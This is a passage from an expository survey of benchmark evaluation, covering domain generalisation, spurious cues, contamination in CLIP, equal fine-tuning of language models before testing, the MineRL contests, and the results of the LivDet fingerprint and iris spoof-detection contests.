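Miller and colleagues trained models on random subsets of CIFAR-10, from 1% to 80% of the images. Smaller subsets lowered accuracy, but the models stayed on the same line relating scores on the old test to scores on the new one. Models trained only on ImageNet, with no CIFAR-10 training data, followed a separate line on which the two scores were closer together. Part of the usual drop in score on the new test therefore comes from what models learn from the benchmark's own training set.

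Some changes of domain did break the pattern. On Camelyon17, a set of breast-tissue images, models had to spot tumours in slides from a hospital that was absent from the training data. Models that scored 95% on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. This 45-point spread among models that tied on the old test persisted when Miller and colleagues averaged ten training runs of each model, but it may overstate the real differences. Images from one hospital resemble each other, so thousands of them can carry only as much information as a far smaller number of independent images. In a simulation with near-copies of CIFAR-10 images, shrinking the effective test set in this way made scores in the new domain much more erratic. A test at a third hospital might rank the same models differently.

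If progress in the old domain carries over to the new one, methods designed for new domains may have little to add. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested this with DomainBed, a collection of seven datasets that each contain several domains. They trained each method on some domains and tested it on another, for example training on photographs and paintings and then classifying sketches. They compared nine methods under the same conditions, including the same rules for choosing settings. Ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the pooled training examples, matched the best published results on all seven datasets when they implemented it carefully. The 2021 version of the paper extended the comparison to fourteen methods.

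The large gains that earlier papers reported from specialised methods may thus have come from better tuning or a different network. Alternatively, the methods may have an advantage that the datasets could not reveal.

### Shortcuts that a new domain leaves intact

A model can learn a spurious correlation, a cue that accompanies the right answer in the training data but isn't what makes it right. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes a model trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many patients with the condition already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis, and the model learned to detect the tube. It would therefore fail on patients who haven't yet been treated, who most need the diagnosis.

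A new domain exposes such a model only if the cue is much less reliable there. Suppose that one detector relies on the appearance of the lung and is right 85% of the time in every hospital, while another relies on the tube and is right 95% of the time in the training hospital. If a second hospital also X-rays most patients after treatment, the tube detector may still score 92% there and outperform the lung detector. If a third hospital X-rays patients before treatment, the tube detector may drop to 50%. Although both hospitals are new domains, only testing at the third would show which detector can diagnose the condition.

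In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a change of domain to reveal a model's reliance on spurious cues. A related paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives one such condition: the non-causal correlations must reverse in the new domain or become much weaker relative to the noise. Under those conditions, accuracy on the line disappears because the models that exploited the cue most successfully lose the most accuracy. A benchmark that still shows accuracy on the line is therefore misspecified for testing robustness to spurious cues, and Salaudeen and colleagues found that most of the leading datasets they audited still showed it.

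On this view, DomainBed's ties are mainly evidence about its datasets. Results on tests with strong artificial cues support this. Most birds in the Waterbirds training set appear against a matching land or water background, and hair colour is correlated with gender in CelebA's photos of celebrity faces. The method in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) beats ordinary training by 38.9 points on Waterbirds and 49.5 on CelebA. However, it uses some unlabelled examples from the target domain, which entrants in a contest with a hidden test set would not have. Most of the other methods compared also gained little or did worse than ordinary training.

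The amount of training data also matters on such tests. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) uses handwritten digits whose colour is a misleading cue. With 500 training examples, ordinary training reached 69.0% in the new domain and the best specialised method reached 74.5%. With 2,000 examples, they reached 90.0% and 91.5%. Such methods help less on DomainBed, and the paper suggests this is because the changes between its domains are subtle and spread over many features instead of one obvious cue.

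A misspecified benchmark may still contain examples that expose shortcuts. In a second paper, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched standard test sets for such examples. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which examples each model classified correctly. They then used an algorithm to search for subsets of a given size on which the correlation between old-domain and new-domain accuracy was as low as possible. The table gives the largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or below, on which models that were more accurate in the old domain tended to be less accurate in the new one.

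| New domain | Full test set | Largest such subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments about other demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Breast tissue, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Object photographs from another collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Breast tissue, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
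| Wildlife photographs from another camera | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches instead of photographs and paintings | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The correlation was 0.86 on the full set of chest X-rays but −0.60 on the subset of 55,000. An average over a whole test set can therefore hide a large group of cases where the ranking is largely reversed. An organiser who reported such groups separately would get a different ranking without collecting new data.

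An algorithm that searches for negative correlations will find some by luck, so Salaudeen and colleagues selected the examples using one group of models and measured the correlation on a second group. Randomly chosen subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the examples that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation, so the result doesn't merely reflect hard or mislabelled items. The selected examples also shared some features, such as partly hidden animals and infrared shots in the wildlife data, and more patients with diseases of the lining of the lungs in the X-rays. But both groups of models were trained on the same data, and the algorithm might select different examples for models trained on other data.

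Choosing a benchmark takes more than checking that new scores depart from the line relating them to old ones. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation between old and new scores negative, so an organiser who sees the ranking reverse might be looking at the effects of bad labels. The size of the change from the old data to the new also matters. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) places the rebuilt ImageNet test at the mild end, where old and new scores rise together. With larger changes, more cues become misleading and the correlation is likely to break down. At the far end, nearly all the cues mislead, and it becomes very difficult to learn anything from the training domain that still works. All systems would probably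 stay close to chance on a benchmark there.

A test that preserves the old ranking of models may still suit a hospital whose patients resemble those in the training data. Salaudeen and colleagues' criticism applies when people take a high score on such a test as evidence that a model will perform well even when the cues it relies on stop being predictive.

### New domains that were already in the training data

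All of this assumes that the organiser knows which domains a system has trained on. Organisers often don't know this for models that learn from the web. The best-studied case is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, using a huge collection of both from the web. CLIP did unusually well on sketches, paintings and other tests that researchers had designed as new domains for ImageNet models.

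One possible reason CLIP generalised well was that it had seen the test images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues examined this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). They found exact or near copies of images from many of these tests in CLIP's training data, but CLIP still generalised well after they corrected for the copies, so the copies did not seem to be the main reason.

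Their follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), argues that removing copies was not enough. It distinguishes sample contamination, where the training data include the test items, from domain contamination, where they include other items of the same kind. A web collection with every copy of a test sketch removed still contains many other sketches. To remove these too, the team trained a classifier to tell natural photographs from renditions such as drawings and paintings, and used it to build a training set of natural photographs only. A CLIP model trained on this set did much worse on renditions. The original model's success therefore depended a good deal on having seen renditions in training, and less on an ability to handle unfamiliar styles.

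*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) supports the same conclusion. CLIP had a clear advantage on natural changes of domain, for which its training data contained similar images, but not on the study's other robustness tests, which included synthetic changes. The study checked only a small part of CLIP's training data for overlap, so the real overlap may be larger.

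Contamination can also affect tests that supply training data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that DomainBed's rules do not address pretrained weights, the settings a network has already learned from another dataset, so the weights can leak information about the supposedly unseen domain.

Domain contamination is a harder problem for re-basing than sample contamination. An organiser can prevent sample contamination by writing new items and keeping them hidden, as Zhang and colleagues did with GSM1k. But GSM1k still tested grade-school maths, and every developer could have collected plenty of practice material for that domain.

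A low score in a domain the organiser believes to be new at least shows that the domain is difficult for current systems. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), the best large vision-language model (a type that answers questions about images) scored only 37.9% on questions built around spurious cues, despite web-scale training. A high score is harder to interpret, because the system may have generalised or may have trained on similar material. In the follow-up on CLIP, the researchers could separate these explanations only because they chose the training data and trained the models themselves.

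## Experiments that give every system the same training

The CLIP researchers could choose what their models trained on, but an evaluator who receives a finished model cannot undo its training. Hardt proposes that the evaluator add training data instead of withholding it, by giving every system the same preparation for the test.

### Training on the test task

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) uses "training on the test task" to mean any practice that brings knowledge of a benchmark's tasks into training. For example, a developer might add questions and answers to the training text, or choose the mix of text based on trial models' benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct version, which scores documents by their similarity to benchmark examples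 and by default keeps the top-scoring tenth of the text.

Training a model on the kind of task a benchmark tests isn't cheating, because the test items can stay out of the training data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues doubt that anyone can detect or forbid it. They compare it to altitude training, which left runners better prepared for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers let everyone train at altitude rather than banning it.

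To measure the effect, they tested 56 base models, which are language models that developers have not yet tuned to follow instructions. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. The benchmarks were GSM8k and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The team compared models from before and after November 2023, around the time when developers' reports began to mention such practices. Newer models often had more computing power behind them, so the team fitted an equation that allows for this:

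accuracy = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θN

C is the amount of compute used in pretraining, the main training on general text, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. Models below the threshold c score no better than r, and above it accuracy rises linearly with log C at a rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. This advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8k.

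The team then fine-tuned every model, training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8k about 600,000 maths problems. Older models improved a lot, often from chance level, while newer ones gained little. The newer models' advantage was no longer statistically significant on either benchmark. On GSM8k, models moved by an average of 7.7 places in the ranking, and one moved by 21. The team also measured how far the newer models had raised the best accuracy at each level of compute. Fine-tuning all the models reduced this improvement to a sixth of its original size.

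The newer models may still have had some advantage on GSM8k. In a related regression, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimate this advantage at zero after fine-tuning, but with a standard error of 3.2 points, so a real advantage of up to about six points could have gone unnoticed. The estimate for MMLU is more than three times as precise.

Further experiments link the original gap to preparation. When the team fine-tuned only the older models, they outperformed the versions without fine-tuning by about as much as the newer models had. Fine-tuning both groups removed the difference again. The team also changed the format of two other tests, ARC Challenge (school science questions, unrelated to Chollet's ARC) and HellaSwag (common sense). Evaluators usually check which answer a model rates as the most likely continuation of the question, and newer models had no clear advantage in that format.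 When the team listed the answers and asked for a letter, as MMLU does, a gap of similar size to MMLU's appeared. The questions were the same in both formats, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation for the gap, and the newer models had instead become better at answering multiple-choice questions.

A hidden test set does not prevent this. The organisers of a public leaderboard considered two of its newer benchmarks free of contamination. Access to GPQA's science questions is restricted, and MuSR, a reasoning test, was new. Newer models still did better on both than older models at equal compute, and fine-tuning removed the difference.

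Fine-tuning shrank the gap less on two harder tests, by 19% on MMLU-Pro and by 33% on the hardest MATH problems, and the gap remained significant on both. One possible reason is that most of the fine-tuning questions had four options, while MMLU-Pro's have ten. When the team cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the remaining gap fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. The newer models may also be better at hard problems.

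### Rankings after equal preparation

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, made this adjustment into a general procedure and examined whether different benchmarks then rank models in the same order. They used 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks, covering subjects from grammar to medicine. For every combination of model and benchmark, they did the following:

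1. Fine-tune the model on up to 50,000 examples from the benchmark's own training set, trying three learning rates.
2. Choose the version that scores best on separate validation data.
3. Run that version on the test set.

Agreement between model rankings, measured with Kendall's τ, rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

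| Measure | Models as released | After equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average τ across all pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| τ between the two maths benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Average τ between NQ-Open (factual questions) and the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Share of the variation in scores that a single factor explains | 70% | 86% |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.52 means that two benchmarks order 76% of model pairs the same way, and a τ of 0.76 means 88%.

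To check whether fine-tuning had created this agreement or only revealed it, Zhang and colleagues measured how well the base models predicted ordinary text from 2025, which none of them could have seen in training. The base models' ranking on this measure closely matched the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (an average τ of 0.78). This suggests that fine-tuning revealed differences that already existed between the models.

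That difference is largely one of scale. The largest model had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and the single factor in the table rises with pretraining compute. As with accuracy on the line, agreement over such a wide range does not show that the top models would keep their order. But rankings of the same models agreed much less before fine-tuning, so giving the models the same training did remove a distortion from the rankings.

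Giving every system the same training is less useful against saturation. Fine-tuning usually raises scores, so it cannot make room for improvement on a benchmark where the leading systems already score near the maximum. It can help when scores are too low to tell models apart. The Pythia models all scored at chance on MMLU and GSM8K as released, and the larger ones pulled ahead only after fine-tuning.

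### Revealing an ability or teaching it

The case for equal preparation is strongest if fine-tuning only familiarises a model with the test. But training on 600,000 maths problems may also teach it maths. If so, equal scores afterwards do not show that the older models were already as good at maths as the newer ones. The experiment with answer formats supports the familiarity explanation, but only for multiple-choice tests.

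The choice of fine-tuning data also affects scores. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small maths model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, varied by more than 16% depending on the dataset. An evaluator who fine-tunes every model on the same dataset may therefore favour the models that the dataset suits.

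Their alternative needs only one solved example. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. The model first practises on the solved example. It then answers each benchmark question 32 times and earns a reward whenever it gives its most common answer to that question, so the evaluator doesn't need to supply correct answers for this stage. On MATH500, the choice of example changed the result by less than 1%.

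Wang and Heckel applied this to the maths model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other developers had further trained for reasoning. The reported scores of those versions averaged 27 points above the original's. After all the models received the same training, the gap nearly disappeared, although a version that had learned from the outputs of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept an advantage. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task.

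The treatment may instead have reproduced a real improvement, since several of those versions had gone through reinforcement learning on maths problems. Results for a model from the Llama family fit the familiarity explanation better. The original rose from a reported 0.6% on MATH500 to 40.5%, while its reasoning version fell from 50.0% to 46.3%. Because the original improved that much from one solved example, it had probably learned most of the maths already.

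Rewarding the most common answer is risky because unanimous answers earn the reward whether or not they are right. On a benchmark of hospital diagnoses, a model that skipped the solved example learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time. The method is also poorly suited to programming, where agreement between answers is weak evidence that the code works.

### Contests in which the organisers do the training

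All these methods add equal training to systems whose earlier training was unequal. A contest can go further if entrants submit a learning procedure, which the organisers train from scratch. The MineRL competitions did this with the video game Minecraft. A program had to obtain a diamond, which requires gathering wood, making tools, mining stone and smelting iron. It scored points for each milestone, with later ones worth far more.

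Every team received the same recordings of human play, about 60 million frames. *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (Guss, Codel and Hofmann, 2019) explains that the organisers could replay these recordings with different graphics to produce training data for an altered version of the game. The contest therefore tested whether the learning procedure worked in a new domain, rather than whether an already trained program could cope with one.

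*Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) describes how the competition's two rounds worked. In round 1, entrants trained their own programs. In round 2, the 13 best teams that had kept to the rules could each submit up to five learning procedures. The organisers deleted any file larger than 4 MB, to keep teams from submitting trained models, and cut the programs off from the internet. They then trained each entry for six days, with at most 8 million frames of play (about 110 hours). For this training, they altered the controls and used graphics that the teams had never seen.

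The 2019 rules banned hand-written strategies, but a committee had to search for them in the code, which took longer than expected. For 2020, the organisers made such strategies almost impossible to write. Guss, Milani and colleagues explain in *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (2021) that a neural network turned every action, and every reading of the items a player carried, into a list of 64 numbers. A second network translated the program's choices back into game actions. Entrants could not tell which numbers meant "make planks", so they couldn't write a rule that used that action. Many teams instead had their programs cluster the human players' actions automatically. Each entry could train for four days on a single graphics processor.

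| | 2019, round 1 | 2019, round 2 | 2020, round 1 | 2020, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who trained the programs | Entrants | Organisers | Entrants | Organisers |
| Top score | 48.4 | 61.6 | 19.8 | 72.5 |
| Second score | 46.8 | 42.4 | 16.5 | 39.6 |
| Fifth score | 29.6 | 17.9 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| Average of the top nine | 31.8 | 25.8 | 8.1 | 16.4 |

No program found a diamond in round 2 of either year. In 2020, a program that got as far as a furnace and a stone pickaxe had 99 points, and a diamond alone was worth 1,024, so the benchmark was far from saturated.

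Scores were much more spread out when the organisers did the training. The gap between first and fifth place grew from 19 points to 44 in 2019, and from 13 to 67 in 2020. In both years, the winner of round 2 had come fifth in round 1. But teams could change their methods between rounds. The 2020 winner learned only from recordings in round 1, then switched to a track that also allowed practice in the game. The results therefore cannot show how much of the extra spread came from retraining and how much came from the new domain.

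Round 1 scores were far lower in 2020 than in 2019, as one would expect if hand-written strategies had helped in 2019. Teams also made fewer submissions in 2020, which Guss and colleagues attribute partly to the pandemic. The encoding did not remove all prior knowledge, because entrants still saw ordinary images and knew that the game was Minecraft. Several designed their procedures around the game's sequence of stages.

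This design is practical only when training takes little compute. In the 2019 contest, each training run lasted a fixed six days, so 13 teams with five entries each could have required 390 machine-days, and the runs delayed the results. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes another contest, whose organisers ran both training and testing for thousands of submissions. Nobody could do the same for large language models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say that retraining even their 56 models on the same data is infeasible.

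### Potential and the finished product

Equal fine-tuning takes much less compute than training from scratch, but still far more than testing. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 10,000 hours of processor time for fine-tuning and 400 for evaluation. With a small model on GSM8k, Wang and Heckel found that an evaluation took 32 times as much compute with conventional fine-tuning, and 6.6 times as much with their own method. Zhang and colleagues argue that evaluators could use fewer benchmarks, since rankings from different benchmarks agree more after equal fine-tuning.

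Access is a harder problem. Fine-tuning a model requires either its weights or a fine-tuning service from its developer, and using identical data does not guarantee equivalent training across services. *FineTuneBench* (2024) found that OpenAI's models could reproduce new facts from their training examples almost perfectly after 30 passes, while Google's Gemini models struggled to memorise them at all. A comparison of the two would therefore partly reflect differences between the services.

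The two remedies also conflict. Zhang and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks come with fine-tuning data, but a contest that withholds training data does not provide any. Organisers could get around this by keeping the data private and using it only to fine-tune submitted models.

A bigger objection is that most people use a model without fine-tuning it. If a developer has prepared its model well for medical questions, equal fine-tuning may hide that the model is better at them. Comparing models at equal pretraining compute can also hide practical progress. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which had similar pretraining compute but is far more expensive to run.

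Testing finished systems without a shared training set does measure what users get, but it cannot separate a good method from good data. Each design therefore answers a different question:

| Design | Question it answers | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Test finished systems, with no shared training set | Which system works best on this test as it is? | Permission to run the systems |
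| Fine-tune every system on the same data, then test | Which system would be the best starting point for someone who will adapt it to this task? | Weights or comparable fine-tuning services, suitable data and more compute |
| Train every learning procedure from scratch | Which procedure learns most from these data within this budget? | The entrants' code and a task that is cheap to train on |

A single system's scores before and after this training can differ a great deal. On the benchmark of hospital diagnoses, the medical model MedGemma-3-4B scored 69.4% as released and 86% after Wang and Heckel trained it. The lower figure is the relevant one for a hospital that plans to use the model unchanged, while the higher one is relevant to a hospital that can adapt the model to its own records.

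## Fingerprint and iris contests before and after training data was withdrawn

Unlike MineRL, whose organisers took over the entrants' training, two long-running biometrics contests left training entirely to the entrants. LivDet-Iris, a contest for detectors of fake irises, stopped supplying training data in 2020, and the older LivDet contest for fingerprints did the same in 2025. *Review of Face Presentation Attack Detection Competitions* (2021) describes a similar rule in a contest for faces, whose organisers shared at most two examples of each known attack.

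Both series supplied training data for years before withdrawing it, so scores from before and after can be compared. But both also changed their test data over the years, so the error rates for each kind of fake are more informative than the winners' overall scores.

### Fingerprint scores up to 2021

The fingerprint contest came close to saturation in 2019, six years before the rule changed. The organisers supplied 6,400 training images from three scanners that year and tested on 6,565 new ones. *LivDet in Action* (Orrù, Casula and colleagues, 2019) reports that the best of 12 algorithms averaged 96.17% accuracy across the scanners. On the Green Bit scanner, eight of the 12 exceeded 99% and the best reached 99.73%, so that part of the contest was saturated. The Digital Persona scanner, which captures only part of the fingerprint, was much harder. One algorithm reached 93.63% there, and the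 others scored between 54% and 89%.

The first and fifth algorithms were one point apart overall. This gives 0.90 on Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index, which they would label very high. However, the algorithms in second to sixth place had identical error rates on the Green Bit scanner and were probably versions of one detector, so their tie is weak evidence that rival methods had converged.

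By then the organisers had already made the test less familiar while still supplying training data. *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) competition series* gives the average error rates of the three best algorithms in each edition:

| Edition | Fakes in the test | Algorithms entered | BPCER (%) | APCER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Familiar materials | 11 | 6.3 | 21.6 |
| 2015 | Some materials absent from training | 12 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
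| 2017 | Only materials absent from training | 17 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2019 | Only materials absent from training | 12 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| 2021 | Only materials absent from training, plus a new way of making fakes | 23 | 1.1 | 27.0 |

Error rates kept falling in 2015 and 2017 even though the contests included unfamiliar materials, partly because entrants switched to deep learning. Error rates then jumped in 2021, and the review offers two explanations.

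The first is ScreenSpoof, a new way of making fakes. The forger photographs a print that the victim left on a smartphone screen and makes a mould from the photograph. In the usual consensual method, a volunteer presses a finger into a soft material, and the forger fills the resulting mould with latex, glue or something similar. The 2021 training set contained no ScreenSpoof fakes.

The second explanation is that the 2021 training set, unusually, contained only silicones and rubbers and no glue. Even on consensual fakes, the three best algorithms had an average APCER of 17.13%. Detectors accepted Mix 1, a mixed material used in both the 2019 and 2021 tests, far more often in 2021, which the review attributes to the missing glue. Organisers can therefore make a test much harder by leaving out part of a shared training set, without withdrawing all of it.

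### LivDet2025

Orrù and colleagues supplied no training data for LivDet2025, the ninth edition, to discourage solutions tuned to the benchmark and to simulate a worst case in which developers have only public data. The University of Cagliari published a looser rule for entrants, asking them to use "state-of-the-art datasets", and the organisers recommended some. Two of the three entrants in the main, contact-based part also declared internal data.

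These three were UNIFESP, from a Brazilian university, and systems from the companies JIIOV Technology and Dermalog. The organisers tested them on two scanners, the Green Bit DactyScan84C and the Dermalog LF10. Challenge 1 combined the detection of fakes with a check of whose finger it was. Challenge 2 required a compact numerical description of each fingerprint alongside the verdict. The accuracies below are for detecting fakes only:

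| System | Declared training data | Challenge 1 (%) | Challenge 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNIFESP | LivDet 2009 to 2017 | 88.96 | 87.28 |
| jiiov | LivDet 2009 to 2015, 2021 and 2023; synthetic images; internal data | 88.28 | 83.27 |
| Derm C (Dermalog) | LivDet 2021; internal data from the LF10 scanner | 60.92 | 84.94 |

Derm C's 60.92% is barely above the 60% that a detector would score by accepting everything. For every comparison with the right person's genuine finger, Challenge 1 had two with someone else's genuine finger and two with a fake, and Derm C let through 96.18% of the fakes. In Challenge 2, with the same declared training data, it let through only 1.24% of consensual fakes on the Dermalog scanner and 3.25% on the Green Bit. A lack of training data cannot explain the difference, and a fault in how the Challenge 1 entry scored its images seems more likely.

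The gap between the best and worst systems was 28 points in Challenge 1 and 4 points in Challenge 2. Most of jiiov's drop between the two challenges came from fakes making up a larger share of the samples, since its error rates hardly changed. UNIFESP had the highest accuracy in both challenges, but its complete system in Challenge 1 rejected 99.7% of genuine users.

The error rates from Challenge 2 show where the detectors failed. Each cell gives the Dermalog scanner first and the Green Bit second:

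| | UNIFESP (%) | jiiov (%) | Derm C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine fingers rejected | 13.3 / 2.2 | 0.9 / 1.8 | 1.8 / 0.9 |
| Consensual fakes accepted | 8.2 / 15.4 | 7.1 / 6.6 | 1.2 / 3.3 |
| ScreenSpoof fakes accepted | 13.2 / 28.1 | 46.2 / 48.8 | 40.3 / 57.5 |

In Challenge 1, jiiov's APCER also rose from 7.0% on consensual fakes to 46.5% on ScreenSpoof fakes with the Dermalog scanner, and from 6.5% to 49.3% with the Green Bit scanner.

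The 2021 contest is a better baseline than 2019 for judging how withdrawing training data affected the 2025 results, because it used the same two scanners and both ways of making fakes, and the organisers still supplied a training set. The fall from 96% in 2019 to 89% in 2025 may therefore reflect other changes. Averaged over systems and scanners, the APCER (the share of fakes accepted as genuine) on consensual fakes in Challenge 2 was 7.0%, compared with 17.1% for the best three in 2021. On ScreenSpoof fakes it was 39%, and the 2021 figure would be about 37% if that year's test had equal numbers of both kinds. The share of genuine fingers rejected rose from 1.1% to 3.5%, mainly because of UNIFESP.

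The fakes were made from partly different materials, and detectors had four more years to improve, so this comparison could miss a moderate effect. Still, it provides no evidence that the new rule made the contest harder. Most of the room for improvement came from ScreenSpoof, which the organisers had introduced four years earlier.

ScreenSpoof may not have been new to all the entrants. Jiiov and Derm C declared training data from LivDet 2021. If that data included the year's test images, the two systems had trained on ScreenSpoof fakes and still missed about half of the new ones. UNIFESP declared only data older than ScreenSpoof, yet it missed the fewest of the new fakes.

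### Test devices in the training data

Entrants had to declare their training data, so outsiders can check which test scanners each system had trained on. LivDet used the Green Bit scanner from 2017 on and the Dermalog scanner from 2021 on. UNIFESP's training data ran only through 2017, so it included Green Bit but not Dermalog. UNIFESP rejected 2.2% of genuine fingers on Green Bit and 13.3% on Dermalog. The other two systems had trained on LivDet data from both scanners and rejected less than 2% on each. This could be a coincidence, since only one system hadn't trained on both scanners, but it is what one would expect if an unfamiliar scanner pushes scores below a fixed threshold.

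The single entrant in the contactless part of the contest was Dermalog's Derm CL. It had trained on an earlier LivDet collection of contactless fingerprints from Clarkson University, which also supplied the test images from three of the four phones. The accuracies are from Challenge 2:

| Phone | Accuracy (%) | Genuine fingers rejected (%) | Fakes accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Galaxy S7 | 99.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
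| iPhone 7 | 96.8 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| iPhone X | 96.0 | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| Huawei P20 Pro (absent from training) | 56.5 | 93.5 | 0.1 |

On the Huawei, Derm CL rejected nearly everything. A detector that rejected every image would have scored about 53%. The system's overall accuracy of 87.26%, which is close to the contact-based results, averages three phones on which the task was nearly solved with the Huawei, on which the detector was useless. Orrù and colleagues describe the evaluation as effectively "intra-dataset", meaning that the training and test images had the same source. They recommend calibrating detectors for each device. This would help if the Huawei had lowered all the scores but genuine fingers still scored higher than fakes. Readers cannot tell from the published error rates whether this happened, because those rates use one fixed threshold.

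The declaration requirement at least made this overlap visible. But outsiders can learn little from a declaration that mentions only "internal data", and two companies' contact-based systems relied partly on such data. Outsiders also can't measure the overlap themselves, because the University of Cagliari will not release the test images.

### The iris series

LivDet-Iris has the longer record without supplied training data. The table is based on *Iris Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Iris)* (Das, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) for the first four editions, *Iris Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Iris)* (Tinsley, Purnapatra and colleagues, 2023) for 2023, and Biometric Update's *Dermalog dominates in iris biometrics liveness detection competition* (2025) for 2025.

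| Edition | New training set | Fakes in the test | Teams | Winner's APCER (%) | Winner's BPCER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Yes | Printed irises, patterned contact lenses | 3 | 5.7 | 28.6 |
| 2015 | Yes | Same two types | 4 | 5.48 | 1.68 |
| 2017 | Yes | Same two types | 3 | 14.71 | 3.36 |
| 2020 | No | Same two types, screens, artificial eyes, eyes of dead people | 3 | 59.10 | 0.46 |
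| 2023 | No | Physical fakes and AI-generated irises | 3 | 39.22 or 85.16 (two winners) | 35.40 or 0.14 |
| 2025 | Not stated in the published outline | Attacks on a payment system, morphed irises, new contact lenses | About 7 | 99.99% accuracy on new lenses | |

For 2013, *Presentation Attack Detection for Iris Recognition* (2018) gives a best APCER of 9.98% and a best BPCER of 12.18%, quite different from Das and colleagues' numbers. With either set of figures, the series was closest to its ceiling in 2015, when the winner's two error rates averaged 3.6%. That average had already risen to 9.0% in 2017, when the organisers still supplied training data but used more sensors.

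In 2020 the average rose to 29.8%. The organisers told entrants to use any data they had, public or private, and released all the earlier LivDet-Iris datasets. They also shared five examples of each attack type, mainly to show the image format, and added three new attack types to the test. Das and colleagues list both changes, in training data and in attack types, among four possible reasons for the higher error. The other two are the scarcity of public data for some attacks and differences in sensors and other conditions between training and test. The contest cannot separate these reasons directly, but the results for each attack type help. The last column gives results for a detector from Michigan State University (MSU) that the organisers ran for comparison, outside the competition.

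| 2020 test | Images | USACH/TOC (winner) | Fraunhofer IGD | Competitor 3 | MSU detector 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed irises accepted (%) | 1,049 | 23.6 | 14.9 | 72.6 | 2.4 |
| Patterned lenses accepted (%) | 4,336 | 66.0 | 72.8 | 43.7 | 3.9 |
| Eyes on an e-reader screen accepted (%) | 81 | 9.9 | 53.1 | 84.0 | 1.2 |
| Artificial eyes and prints with add-ons accepted (%) | 541 | 25.7 | 19.0 | 73.2 | 0.2 |
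| Eyes of dead people accepted (%) | 1,094 | 86.1 | 0.0 | 89.9 | 0.2 |
| All fakes accepted (%) | 7,101 | 59.1 | 48.7 | 57.8 | 2.8 |
| Printed irises and lenses only (%) | 5,385 | 57.8 | 61.5 | 49.3 | 3.6 |
| Genuine irises rejected (%) | 5,331 | 0.5 | 11.6 | 40.3 | 1.6 |

The new attack types explain very little of the rise. Without them, the winner's APCER would have been 57.8% instead of 59.1%, and printed irises and lenses account for about three quarters of the fakes it missed. The proportions of prints and lenses may have differed in 2017, but any mixture of the two would have given the winner a higher rate than that year's 14.71%, because it let through 23.6% of the prints and 66.0% of the lenses.

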